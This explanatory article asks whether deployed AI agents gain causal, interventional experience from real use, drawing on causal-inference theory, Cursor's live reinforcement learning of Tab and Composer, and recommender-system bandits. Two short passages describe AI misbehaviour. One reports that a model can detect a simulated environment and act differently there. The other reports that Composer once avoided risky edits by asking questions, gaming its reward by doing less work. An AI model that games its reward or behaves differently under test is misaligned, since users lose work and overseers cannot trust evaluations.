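# Learning from deployment: can AI agents gain interventional experience from real use?

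## What is interventional experience, and why look for it in deployment?

A learner gains interventional experience by choosing an action and observing what follows from it. A child who drops a spoon to hear it land gains some, and so does a programmer who changes a line of code and reruns the program. Observational data are records of events in which the learner chose nothing, such as text that other people wrote. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from observational data, because their developers train them to predict the next word in an enormous body of recorded text. Developers then have the models practice acting, mostly in training environments, which are simulated settings that a developer can reset at will and where a program scores the model's attempts.

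Companies now also offer language models as agents, programs that take a goal from a user and pursue it over many steps by editing files, running commands or sending messages. Because these actions affect real files and people, deployment (the use of a model by real users on real tasks) might provide broader and more consequential experience of acting than the simulations do. Whether it can, and how soon, depends first on why acting should teach a model anything that reading cannot.

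### Seeing and doing

In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments, Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that Microsoft Office 365 customers who see more error messages and suffer more crashes cancel less often. This is because heavy users run into more errors and are also less likely to leave. An analyst could therefore use crashes to help predict who will stay, but that doesn't mean adding crashes would reduce cancellations.

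If A is "the customer sees an error" and B is "the customer renews", then P(B|A) is the probability of renewal among customers who happened to see an error. P(B|do(A)) is the probability of renewal if someone makes the error happen, regardless of whether it would have happened anyway. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Half the customers are heavy users and half are light users, and 80% of the heavy users and 20% of the light users see an error in a given month. Heavy users renew at 95% without an error and 93% with one, while light users renew at 80% and 78%, so an error lowers renewal by two percentage points in either group. In the pooled records, however, customers who saw an error renew at 90% and those who saw none at 83%, because 80% of the customers who saw errors are heavy users. The pooled records therefore wrongly suggest that errors increase renewal, when forcing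 an error on everyone would give a renewal rate of 85.5% and preventing all errors would give 87.5%.

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His paper *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019) sorts questions into three levels, which are association (what does seeing A tell me about B?), intervention (what happens if I do A?) and counterfactuals (what would have happened had I not done A?). Pearl holds that passive observation alone cannot answer questions about interventions, "regardless of how big the data". *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the claim. For almost every system of causes, in a precise mathematical sense, data at one level do not determine the answers at the levels above, because different mechanisms can produce identical data even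 when the same action would have different effects under each.

An analyst can recover the effect from the records if they also know that usage is the only thing driving both errors and renewals. They take the renewal rate within each group and average over the groups' shares of all customers: P(B|do(A)) = Σ P(B|A,z)P(z), where z is heavy or light use. This again gives 85.5%. But that knowledge has to come from outside the records because, as Pearl noted, the data in a three-variable case like this one can neither confirm nor refute it.

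Software companies avoid the difficulty with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to one of two versions and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar in usage and everything else, measured or not, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the version.

### The case against learning from text

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) applies the argument to language models. Training on a fixed body of text captures P(Y|X), but an agent needs P(Y|do(X)), which is how likely each outcome is if it takes a given action. Neither more text nor a better training objective obviously helps, because according to Pearl, a system that only optimises some property of the observed data stays at the level of association.

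Even people with years of records and a good understanding of a product often cannot tell in advance which changes will work. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. In 2012 an employee working on Bing, the company's search engine, suggested a longer headline for advertisements. The idea sat in a backlog for more than six months until a developer tried it on real users, and it raised revenue by 12%. A model that has only read about such products is unlikely to predict better.

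However, text also contains reports of interventions. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that scientific writing is full of them, such as reports that clamping one variable broke the link between two others. A model trained on these reports learns the results second-hand. This partly answers the theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, which concerns data that contain no interventions. But text covers only the interventions that people thought worth trying and then wrote down. Nobody has published the effect of renaming a function in one particular firm's billing system, for example. Causal knowledge is also not enough without accurate knowledge of how often things occur together. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a model that is wrong about these frequencies has no guarantee of correct inferences about interventions.

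Language models also practice acting through reinforcement learning. The model acts, the developer's program assigns the result a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. The rule a model uses to choose actions based on what it sees is called its policy, and for a language model, the policy is the model itself. Bareinboim and colleagues rightly list reinforcement learning under "doing", because a model in a training environment chooses its actions and receives their consequences.

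The problem with a simulation is that a programmer decides what each action causes. Builders also need tasks that they can reset and score automatically. This favours software, where tests can check the result in seconds, over running a clinic's appointment book or keeping a difficult client. The objection is therefore that the text covers nearly everything but records other people's choices, while the environments record the model's own choices but cover a narrow range of activities.

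### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent needs some grasp of causes, not just good habits, to cope with change.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent in a world of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and the state of the world. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best available. Someone then intervenes by fixing a variable, shifting its values, or doing either on a random fraction of occasions. The agent learns what changed but cannot retrain. They showed that if the agent still decides optimally under every such intervention, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the full causal diagram, including probabilities, of the variables that directly or indirectly affect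 the payoff. If the agent has a little regret, the reconstruction is approximate and is missing some weak causal links. Its error grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small. They also proved the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent guesses each night whether a software build will pass or fail, and scores a point for a right guess. The build fails with a probability p that only the agent knows. An experimenter forces a failure on a random fraction m of nights and tells the agent what m is. The chance of failure is now m + (1 − m)p, and an optimal agent switches its guess from "pass" to "fail" when that reaches one half. If the agent switches at m = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. The experimenter then fixes some other variable, such as the size of the build, and looks for the switch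 again. If it comes at a different m, size influences failure. With enough of these switch points, the experimenter can work out the whole causal diagram. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, an informal account on the Alignment Forum, explains the intuition as an induction, in which an agent that keeps control of its payoff through every disturbance must account for the payoff's direct causes, then for the causes of those causes, and so on.

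The theorem assumes that the best policy depends on the state of the environment, since otherwise one fixed behavior would work everywhere. It also assumes that the agent's decision leaves the environment unchanged, which fits a forecaster better than an agent that edits files. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop this condition, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The strongest assumption is that the agent is robust to interventions on every variable in the environment, which no existing agent comes near. Richens and Everitt expected that robustness to fewer interventions would imply less complete causal knowledge.

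The theorem does not address how the agent acquired its knowledge. Richens and Everitt state that training on a reward may not be enough, because no agent can learn the causal structure from data that do not determine it. The proof supports the view that training data must include the results of interventions unless strong assumptions take their place. But other people could have run those interventions and reported them in a journal. The proof does not show that an agent, such as a language model, must run any itself, or quantify how much interaction an agent needs.

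In a later paper, *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give a hint about the kind of interaction that counts. They considered agents that pursue chains of sub-goals. If an agent can complete chains of up to n steps, with a failure rate δ measured against the best possible agent, its policy contains enough information to predict how the environment responds to each action, with an error that shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. An agent that seeks only immediate results need not have this information. They also trained agents on records of random actions in a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records could handle longer chains, and their policies yielded more accurate models of the world. For domains too complex to model in advance, Richens, Abel and colleagues concluded that "some amount of online learning will be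 necessary", meaning learning while acting, at whatever pace the environment allows, but they did not specify the amount. They worked with a finite, unchanging and fully visible environment, and expected the limits to be tighter in realistic ones.

### Three routes from use to learning

Deployed models, as companies usually run them, learn nothing lasting from what they do. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that set how strongly each of its artificial neurons influences the others. A company picks a saved version of the weights, tests it, releases it and then leaves it unchanged. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights at all. There are good reasons to keep the weights fixed. New training tends to overwrite old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting,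 and malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every remark. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also pointed out that earlier safety tests may not hold for a model that keeps learning after release.

Experience from deployment can still reach a model in three ways. The most familiar is periodic retraining on stored logs. The company records what users asked, what the model did and what resulted, then uses these records to train a later model, mixing in older data to limit forgetting. This learning is delayed, and the logged actions come from a model that the company may have retired by then. The logs can also be misleading because hidden factors may have influenced both the agent's choice and the outcome, as *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) warns.

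Online reinforcement learning shortens the cycle. The released model acts for users, the developer computes a reward from how they respond, and training on that reward adjusts the weights. The developer then releases the new checkpoint and repeats the process with users' responses to it. Because the model trains on the consequences of its own recent actions, training can correct its errors about what an action achieves. The company that makes the code editor Cursor trains models this way.

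The remaining route leaves the model's weights frozen and stores lessons as notes in a database. When a similar task comes up, the system gives the model the relevant notes. Chatbots that seem to remember a user work this way, according to Transformer. A long context window, the span of text a model can take in at once, serves a similar purpose. Several companies' models now accept one to two million tokens (word fragments). A note takes effect immediately, and a person can read, correct or delete it. But it holds only what words can express, and it helps only when the system finds it at the right moment.

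### Four tests for deployment data

Deployment data ranges from a thumbs-up on a birthday poem to the record of an agent moving a company's database over several days. Four questions help determine how much interventional experience a given set of this data contains.

Whether experience is interventional depends on whether the agent chose the action. If a user dictates a command and the agent runs it, the record shows what the user's choice led to. Code that a user writes by hand while the assistant is idle is observational data, even though it is in the product's logs. Many cases fall in between, such as when an agent proposes three fixes and the user picks one.

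Developers may not learn the outcome of an agent's action. If an agent drafts a letter to a landlord and the user copies it and closes the window, the developer never finds out whether the landlord gave way. The feedback that does arrive quickly is often a proxy for the outcome, such as whether the user kept the text. Companies that run A/B tests know this problem well. Kohavi, Tang and Xu advise choosing a measure that changes within the length of the experiment and that the company believes will drive its long-term aims, and they describe finding one as the hard part.

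The value of deployment experience depends partly on how varied and how weighty the situations were. Variety is central because, according to the results on robust agents, an agent needs causal knowledge to be competent under many different changes. A million nearly identical autocompletions therefore add much less than a million varied situations would. A situation is weighty if the action mattered to somebody and its effects played out over several steps. In deployment, the weightier the action, the less freedom a company has to experiment with it. A firm can alter a recommendation algorithm in an afternoon, whereas a change to flight-control software in the United States needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration.

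What an agent learns during a task may not last beyond the conversation. For example, an agent may discover at step 12 that a client's server rejects large files, and use that fact correctly until step 40. If the conversation then ends without a saved note, and no model is later trained on the log, the next agent to use that server will have to discover this again.

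## How does a product train its model on live users?

Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name, has published the fullest account of training on live users. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and renamed the editor Grok Build that November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Cursor has trained two models on users' reactions. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole tasks. The method is easiest to follow in Tab, which makes a single small choice each time.

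### When to suggest and when to stay silent

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor Tab predicts what they will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to the company post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov, 2025).

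Wrong suggestions distract people, and a more capable model doesn't fully solve the problem. Sometimes the code gives no clue to what the programmer will do next, and then it is best to suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, handled this with a separate filter. Parth Thakkar, who examined Copilot's internals in 2022, found a small statistical model that scored each situation using 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jain's best guess is that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

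Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that people reject, so it trained the model with a reward. In the simplified version that Jain describes, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion has an expected reward of +0.15 when the chance of acceptance p is 0.4 and −0.15 when p is 0.1, so the model does better to show the first suggestion and withhold the second. A model that maximizes this reward therefore shows a suggestion only when p is above 0.25.

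The same algebra works for any threshold t. Rewards of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection give an expected reward of p − t, so Cursor could copy Copilot's 15% cutoff with rewards of 0.85 and −0.15. Choosing the threshold means judging how much distraction a useful suggestion is worth. At 25%, three rejections cancel out one acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more edits there.

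### From rewards to weights

The reward tells Cursor how good an action was, but training also needs a rule for changing the model's weights. Cursor uses a policy gradient method. The policy, written π(a|s,θ), is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in state s. For Tab, the state is the programmer's codebase at that moment, and the actions are all the suggestions it could make, plus silence. J(θ) is the average reward over the states that users bring and the actions that the model takes in them. The policy gradient theorem is

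∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s,θ) · R(s,a)].

Here ∇ means the direction in which to change the weights to raise a quantity fastest, and E means an average. For each recorded action, the trainer calculates the change in the weights that would make the action more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and averages the results over all the records. This makes actions with positive rewards more likely and actions with negative rewards less likely.

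The proof starts with J(θ), the sum of P(s) π(a|s,θ) R(s,a) over all states and actions, where P(s) is how often state s comes up. Only π depends on the weights, so the gradient of J is the sum of P(s) ∇π(a|s,θ) R(s,a). Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, this equals the sum of P(s) π(a|s,θ) ∇ log π(a|s,θ) R(s,a). That sum is the average of ∇ log π(a|s,θ) R(s,a) over the states that come up and the actions the model takes in them, so a developer can estimate it from a record of what the model did.

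As a simple example of this estimate, suppose the model has one adjustable weight, which currently gives it a 50% chance of showing a suggestion. Each record then moves the weight by half the reward, or +0.375 for an acceptance, −0.125 for a rejection and 0 if the model shows nothing. If programmers accept 40% of the suggestions, the average movement over all requests is 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.375 − 0.6 × 0.125) = +0.0375, so the model shows suggestions more often. If they accept 10%, the average is −0.0375, and the model shows them less often. Cursor can do this by recording whether programmers accept suggestions, without knowing why they do.

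The method needs the model to act with some randomness. If Tab never made suggestions in a certain kind of file, the records would contain no evidence about whether programmers would have welcomed them, and the model could not learn that it should have made them.

### Why the data must be fresh

The average in the theorem is over the actions of the model being trained. After an update, the stored records describe the previous version's behavior, so training on them can push the model in the wrong direction.

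Suppose Tab can offer either of two suggestions in some situation, and programmers accept A 45% of the time and B 55% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B, so B is better. The old model offered A 90% of the time, and the updated model offers each half the time. Training pushes the model toward each suggestion in proportion to its expected reward times how often it was offered. In fresh data, the push is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 toward A and 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 toward B, so training correctly favors B. In the old records, the push is 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 toward A and 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 toward B, so training would favor A just because the old model offered it more often. A developer who knows how likely the old model was to take each action can correct for this by reweighting the records, but the estimates get noisier the more the two models differ.

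On-policy data comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. To get it for Tab, Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to users and see how they react. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 steps a day. At 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million arrive in that time, but Jain does not report what share the checkpoint in training handled. According to Jain, most other providers trained on fixed datasets or on the judgments of paid labelers, and released a new model every few months.

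### What Tab learned

Jain reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that its suggestions had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is relative and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01.

If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new model would make 79 and programmers would accept 38.4% of them, which is again about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The total simplified reward would rise from 5.0 to 10.6, even though programmers would get almost no additional help, only fewer interruptions.

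The model probably also learned to make somewhat better suggestions. If it had only dropped 21 of every 100 suggestions, all of them unwanted, the accept rate would have risen from 30% to 38% (30 out of 79), a relative gain of 27%. In practice, programmers would have accepted some of the withheld suggestions. If they would have accepted one in ten, the model lost about two acceptances and must have made them up with better suggestions elsewhere. Still, much of the gain came from learning when not to make a suggestion.

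This reading has some weak points. Jain does not give the old accept rate or the size of the comparison. If 28% meant percentage points, a rate of 30% would have become 58%, and programmers would have accepted about 50% more suggestions than before. The wording better fits a relative increase, though. Accepted suggestions might also have become longer, since the real reward takes length into account. Programmers can also accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

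Tab's experience is interventional, but the only response is a keypress, which comes before anyone runs the code. The records therefore contain a lot about what programmers will accept but very little about what the code does.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer can affect far more than Tab can, because it reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the web until it has finished a task. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the Tab approach to Composer.

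Cursor already trained Composer in simulated coding sessions. Jackson and colleagues explain that the computer an agent works on is fairly easy to simulate, but the person who directs it is much harder. Other developers have built models that imitate users, but these models introduce errors of their own. Training on real sessions avoids the need to simulate users. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an undated Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, gave another reason to distrust simulations. He said that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment, and that it then behaves differently than it does in production.

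Each cycle of live training has five steps:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to Composer's work and translates their responses into signals.
2. Cursor's data systems collect billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint and distill the signals into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, to make sure that it has not become significantly worse at anything they cover.
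5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and users' reactions to it supply the data for the next cycle.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a new checkpoint up to four times a day and keep the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. Even then, the signal is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches of data to see any progress. They expect that training on older data would be even harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

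The tests in the fourth step include CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the typical task comes with a short, vague request (a median of 390 characters, against 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks) and needs 181 changed lines of code. These tasks look more like real work than most benchmarks do, but they run in a simulated environment. So even a model that learns from live users must pass a simulated test before each release, and that test cannot catch a decline in anything it does not measure, such as how the model deals with an impatient user over a long session.

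### Reading the A/B test

Cursor ran A/B tests of the live training on Composer 1.5 behind Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%.

An A/B test is the right design for this question, but Jackson and colleagues do not report the starting rates, the number of users, the length of the test or any margin of error, which makes the result hard to judge. They also do not say which checkpoints they compared or how many five-hour cycles separated them, so nobody outside the company can work out how much each cycle adds.

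Detecting changes this small takes a lot of data. Suppose that 10% of conversations contained a dissatisfied message and that the new version reduced this to 9.69%, a relative fall of 3.1%. By a standard rule of thumb, a test would need about 150,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A product of Cursor's size could collect that many quickly, so the effects may well be real, though modest.

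The edit measure has the same ambiguity as Tab's accept rate. If an agent makes 100 edits and users keep 70, it can raise that share by skipping its ten riskiest edits. If users would have kept four of those ten, they now keep 66 of 90, or 73%, but get less useful work. Composer did at one point learn to avoid risky edits by asking questions instead. Cursor corrected the reward when it noticed, but Jackson and colleagues do not report how many edits each version made in the A/B test.

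Part of Composer's reward also comes from its edits. If the reward depends on whether users keep an edit, the A/B test partly measures whether training raised the number it was designed to raise. A gain there is weaker evidence that the model improved than a gain in something outside the reward, such as how many users renew their subscriptions.

### From one choice to many

Tab makes one choice and gets one reward. Composer makes a long series of choices, and each one changes what it faces next. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* sets this out formally. The agent receives a task x, takes an action a₁, sees a response y₁ (the contents of a file, say, or an error message), takes an action a₂, and so on for T actions. At each step the policy depends on everything so far. Researchers call one complete attempt a rollout. The policy gradient for a rollout with a single reward R is

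∇J(θ) = E[R · Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁, θ)].

The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the model's choices and the environment's responses, so its logarithm is a sum. The terms for the responses drop out of the gradient because the model's weights do not affect how the environment responds to a given action. So, as with Tab, the developer does not need to know how the codebase or the user will react.

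However, the same reward R now multiplies every action in the rollout. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs the model during Composer's training, mentioned sessions of about 50 turns. If a 50-turn session ends badly because the agent edited the wrong file at turn 12, training makes all 50 actions less likely, including the 49 sensible ones. These errors average out only over a great many sessions. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as sessions get longer.

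Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a partial remedy, which the company used to train that model in 2026. Suppose the agent calls a tool that does not exist, receives an error and carries on. One mistake among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at that point in the record, such as a list of the available tools, and measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. The method requires a person or program to identify where the agent went wrong.

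Live training is also harder because the model gets only one attempt at each task. In simulation, Dzhulgakov explained, the model might make 16 or 128 attempts from the same starting point, and the trainer learns from the differences between them. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 12 of 16 attempts succeed. The trainer subtracts the group's average of 0.75, so each success counts as +0.25 and each failure as −0.75. All 16 attempts are at the same task, so its difficulty cancels out. A real user asks once, and by the time they respond, their code has changed. If the user is unhappy, the trainer cannot easily tell whether the agent did badly or the task was nearly impossible. This is another reason the live loop needs such large batches.

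In Pearl's terms, repeated simulated attempts come close to showing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, while a live session shows only what followed from the actions the agent took. A live session still provides interventional experience, but it is less informative than a set of simulated sessions.

Live training also uses computers inefficiently. In simulation, new attempts begin while the trainer is still learning from earlier ones, so some of the trainer's data are slightly out of date. According to Dzhulgakov, each training step takes 5 to 15 minutes. A five-hour live cycle lasts as long as 20 to 60 of these steps. Cassano described live training as "pretty inefficient", because Cursor keeps it fully on-policy and expensive chips sit idle while the company waits for users. He expected to shorten the cycle at first, then lengthen it as agents take on longer tasks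 and users take longer to judge them. Most of Composer's users currently respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring fewer but clearer responses, because users will be judging finished work.

Mistakes are also more serious than in simulation, because a failed attempt wastes a customer's time as well as computing time. Cassano pointed out that a model therefore can't be built from live use alone, since nobody would use a bad model for long enough to train it. Cursor first teaches the model to reason and use tools in simulation, and begins live training only when the model is good enough to sell. Dzhulgakov called the live stage "the cherry on top", and Cassano hoped that it would one day play a much larger part.

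### How much of Composer comes from live use?

The latest evidence that Cursor uses the loop is from the spring of 2026. The A/B results are for Composer 1.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* from March describes continued pretraining on a large body of code, followed by reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, but does not mention live training. A few weeks after Composer 2 launched, however, Cassano confirmed in the Sequoia Capital interview that Cursor was also training on real users, with updates every few hours.

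Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May. Its announcement covers the hints described above and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 had, but not the live training loop. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes the model as following Composer 2's recipe. Cursor trained its later models with SpaceX's AI division, and they are bigger and less specialized. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* mentions trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents. Training on these records amounts to retraining on stored logs. For the next major upgrade, described in *Introducing Grok 4.7*, Cursor ran reinforcement learning for longer and shifted it toward problems that take many hours. Neither Grok announcement mentions live training, but this is weak evidence that Cursor has stopped, since the Composer 2 report also omitted the loop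 when it was probably running.

Cursor has not published how much of its training comes from live use. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026). But the rest also covers the continued pretraining and the simulated sessions, and Robinson did not break it down. Cassano and Dzhulgakov's remarks suggest that the live share is small.

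Test scores also suggest that live training contributed less than continued pretraining and simulated practice. Kimi K2.5, the open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that Composer 2 started from, scores 36.0 on CursorBench. Continued pretraining and simulated practice raised the score to 61.3, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5. The live loop's gains of 2% to 3% are on different measures, so they can't be compared directly with these scores.

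An update to a model's weights lasts only as long as the company keeps building on those weights. Composer 2 started again from Kimi K2.5, so it did not inherit, through the weights, whatever Composer 1.5 had learned from users in early 2026. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi checkpoint. Lessons from live use could still have reached these models indirectly, for instance if Cursor trained on logs of earlier sessions or designed simulated tasks around what users had asked for. The Composer 2 team did choose its training tasks to reflect the most common uses of the product.

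### Other developers

No other developer appears to have documented a product that retrains its model on live users every few hours, though other companies may do this without publishing it. In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the AI labs were "throwing away the most valuable data" by relying on simulated environments.

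The closest published system to Cursor's is OpenClaw-RL, a research framework from Princeton University that updates an agent's weights while people are using it, as The Decoder reported in *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*. One component answers the user while another scores the previous answer and a third adjusts the weights, so the user never has to wait for training. It can also train in as many as 128 cloud environments at once. Cursor remains the only documented case of a company running such a system on a large base of paying customers.

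## When does a record of use show what the agent caused?

The log of a deployed agent's work is interventional because the agent chose the actions in it. But a developer who simply compares the outcomes of different actions can still draw the wrong conclusion. Users decide which tasks to hand over and which of the agent's actions to approve or block, and they often fix the results later, where the developer can't see. The agent also fits its actions to the task, so it may try one approach mostly on easy work and another mostly on hard work.

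### How the better action can look worse

Suppose a coding agent offers either a large or a small edit, and the developer logs whether the user keeps it. The log covers 500 easy projects and 500 hard ones.

| Projects | Large edits offered | Large edits kept | Small edits offered | Small edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Hard | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
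| All | 500 | 340 (68%) | 500 | 210 (42%) |

Users kept small edits more often than large ones in both easy and hard projects. In the pooled figures, however, large edits look far better, because the agent offered them mostly in easy projects, where users keep almost everything. Project difficulty is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

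The same thing happens in real data. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) cites a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients in each group. Overall, open surgery succeeded for 78% of patients and a less invasive procedure for 83%. But surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, who tend to recover with either treatment.

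Bottou and colleagues found a similar reversal in the advertisements on Bing. Users clicked the second ad on a page more often when the system predicted that the top ad would be popular (7.5% against 6.2%). But when the researchers split the pages by the predicted popularity of the second ad, users in both groups clicked it less often when the top ad was predicted to be popular. The likely explanation is that people who are shopping click on more ads of every kind. The researchers warned that another, unknown confounder could reverse the result again.

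### Weighting by propensity

An action's propensity is the probability with which the system chose it. In the invented log, the agent offered a large edit with probability 0.8 in easy projects and 0.2 in hard ones. Inverse propensity scoring divides each outcome by the propensity of the action, so that records of rare choices count for more. The estimated value of an action a, over N records, is

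V(a) = (1/N) Σ 1{aₜ = a} · rₜ / pₜ.

Here rₜ is the reward in record t (1 if the user kept the edit and 0 if not), pₜ is the propensity, and 1{aₜ = a} equals 1 if the agent took action a and 0 if it did something else. For the two kinds of edit, this gives:

- Large: (320/0.8 + 20/0.2) / 1000 = (400 + 100) / 1000 = 50%
- Small: (90/0.2 + 120/0.8) / 1000 = (450 + 150) / 1000 = 60%

These are the shares of edits that users would keep if the agent always offered large edits, or always small ones, in all 1,000 projects. The formula works because the propensity, p, cancels out. If an action would yield r in a project and the agent takes it with probability p, the record contributes r/p with probability p and zero otherwise, which averages to r.

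Averaging over easy and hard projects, as with the heavy and light users of Office 365, also gives 50% and 60%. But that method requires the analyst to know that difficulty matters and to have measured it. Inverse propensity scoring requires only the probability with which the agent chose its action. The agent might base its choice on many details of the codebase, and the analyst would not need to know which of them mattered.

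An analyst can also use one log to evaluate many rules, including rules the agent never followed. One such rule is to offer large edits in easy projects and small ones in hard projects, and its value is (320/0.8 + 120/0.8) / 1000 = 55%. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) cite an estimate that the data needed for 21 A/B tests is enough to compare a billion rules.

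Cursor's live training loop has little need for this correction, because it trains the current model on that model's own choices. Developers who train later models on stored logs need it more, because the old model's habits shape those logs.

### What recommender systems learned

Recommender systems, which choose what each visitor to a website sees, faced this problem years before language models did. A news site can record whether a visitor clicks on the article it shows, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. This is called a contextual bandit problem, in which a system observes a context, makes one choice, and receives the payoff of that choice only.

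Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, tested new algorithms on a log from Yahoo's front page. In May 2009 the site showed a random group of visitors articles picked at random from a pool that editors had chosen. The researchers kept a record if the algorithm they were testing would have picked the article the visitor saw, and discarded it otherwise. With K articles in the pool, this keeps about one record in K, and they proved that the remaining records have the same distribution as a live test. On about 36 million records, their best algorithm earned 12.5% more clicks than a simple one that ignored differences between visitors.

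Bottou and colleagues showed that a system can learn from much gentler randomization. Bing sets a minimum score that an ad must reach to appear above the search results. On 22 million result pages over five weeks, the researchers multiplied this minimum by a random number, between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They then reweighted the log to predict the effect of other minimum scores. Their prediction for a minimum about 18% lower was accurate when they tested it on a separate group of pages. The randomization put slightly more ads above the results but did not significantly change clicks or revenue. The predictions were much less certain outside the range the researchers had tried.

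Agarwal and colleagues built the method into a continuous loop called the Decision Service. On the homepage of Microsoft's news site MSN, it picked an article at random 33% of the time and otherwise followed its best current policy. It gave each visitor ten minutes to click and released an updated model every five minutes. In a two-week A/B test on one prominent part of the page, it got over 25% more clicks than the editors' ordering, and visitors came back at least as often and stayed at least as long. Clicks rose 5.3% on a second part of the page, which had ten times the traffic.

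These systems learned causal facts, but narrow ones, such as how often a certain kind of visitor will click on a certain article today. The knowledge went out of date quickly. A policy that Agarwal and colleagues trained on one day's data earned 73% as many clicks the next day as a policy trained on the new day's data, and 46% as many the day after. The systems did not learn why people clicked or what they did with the information. Editors chose the articles, so the systems learned nothing about the ones the editors left out.

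Bottou and colleagues' predictions also assumed that users and advertisers would not change their behavior in response. Over a longer period they would, because people who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore ads or switch to another search engine. A system that makes one choice and collects its reward has little reason to learn about such effects. This fits Richens, Abel and colleagues' finding that an agent seeking only immediate results need not model how its environment responds.

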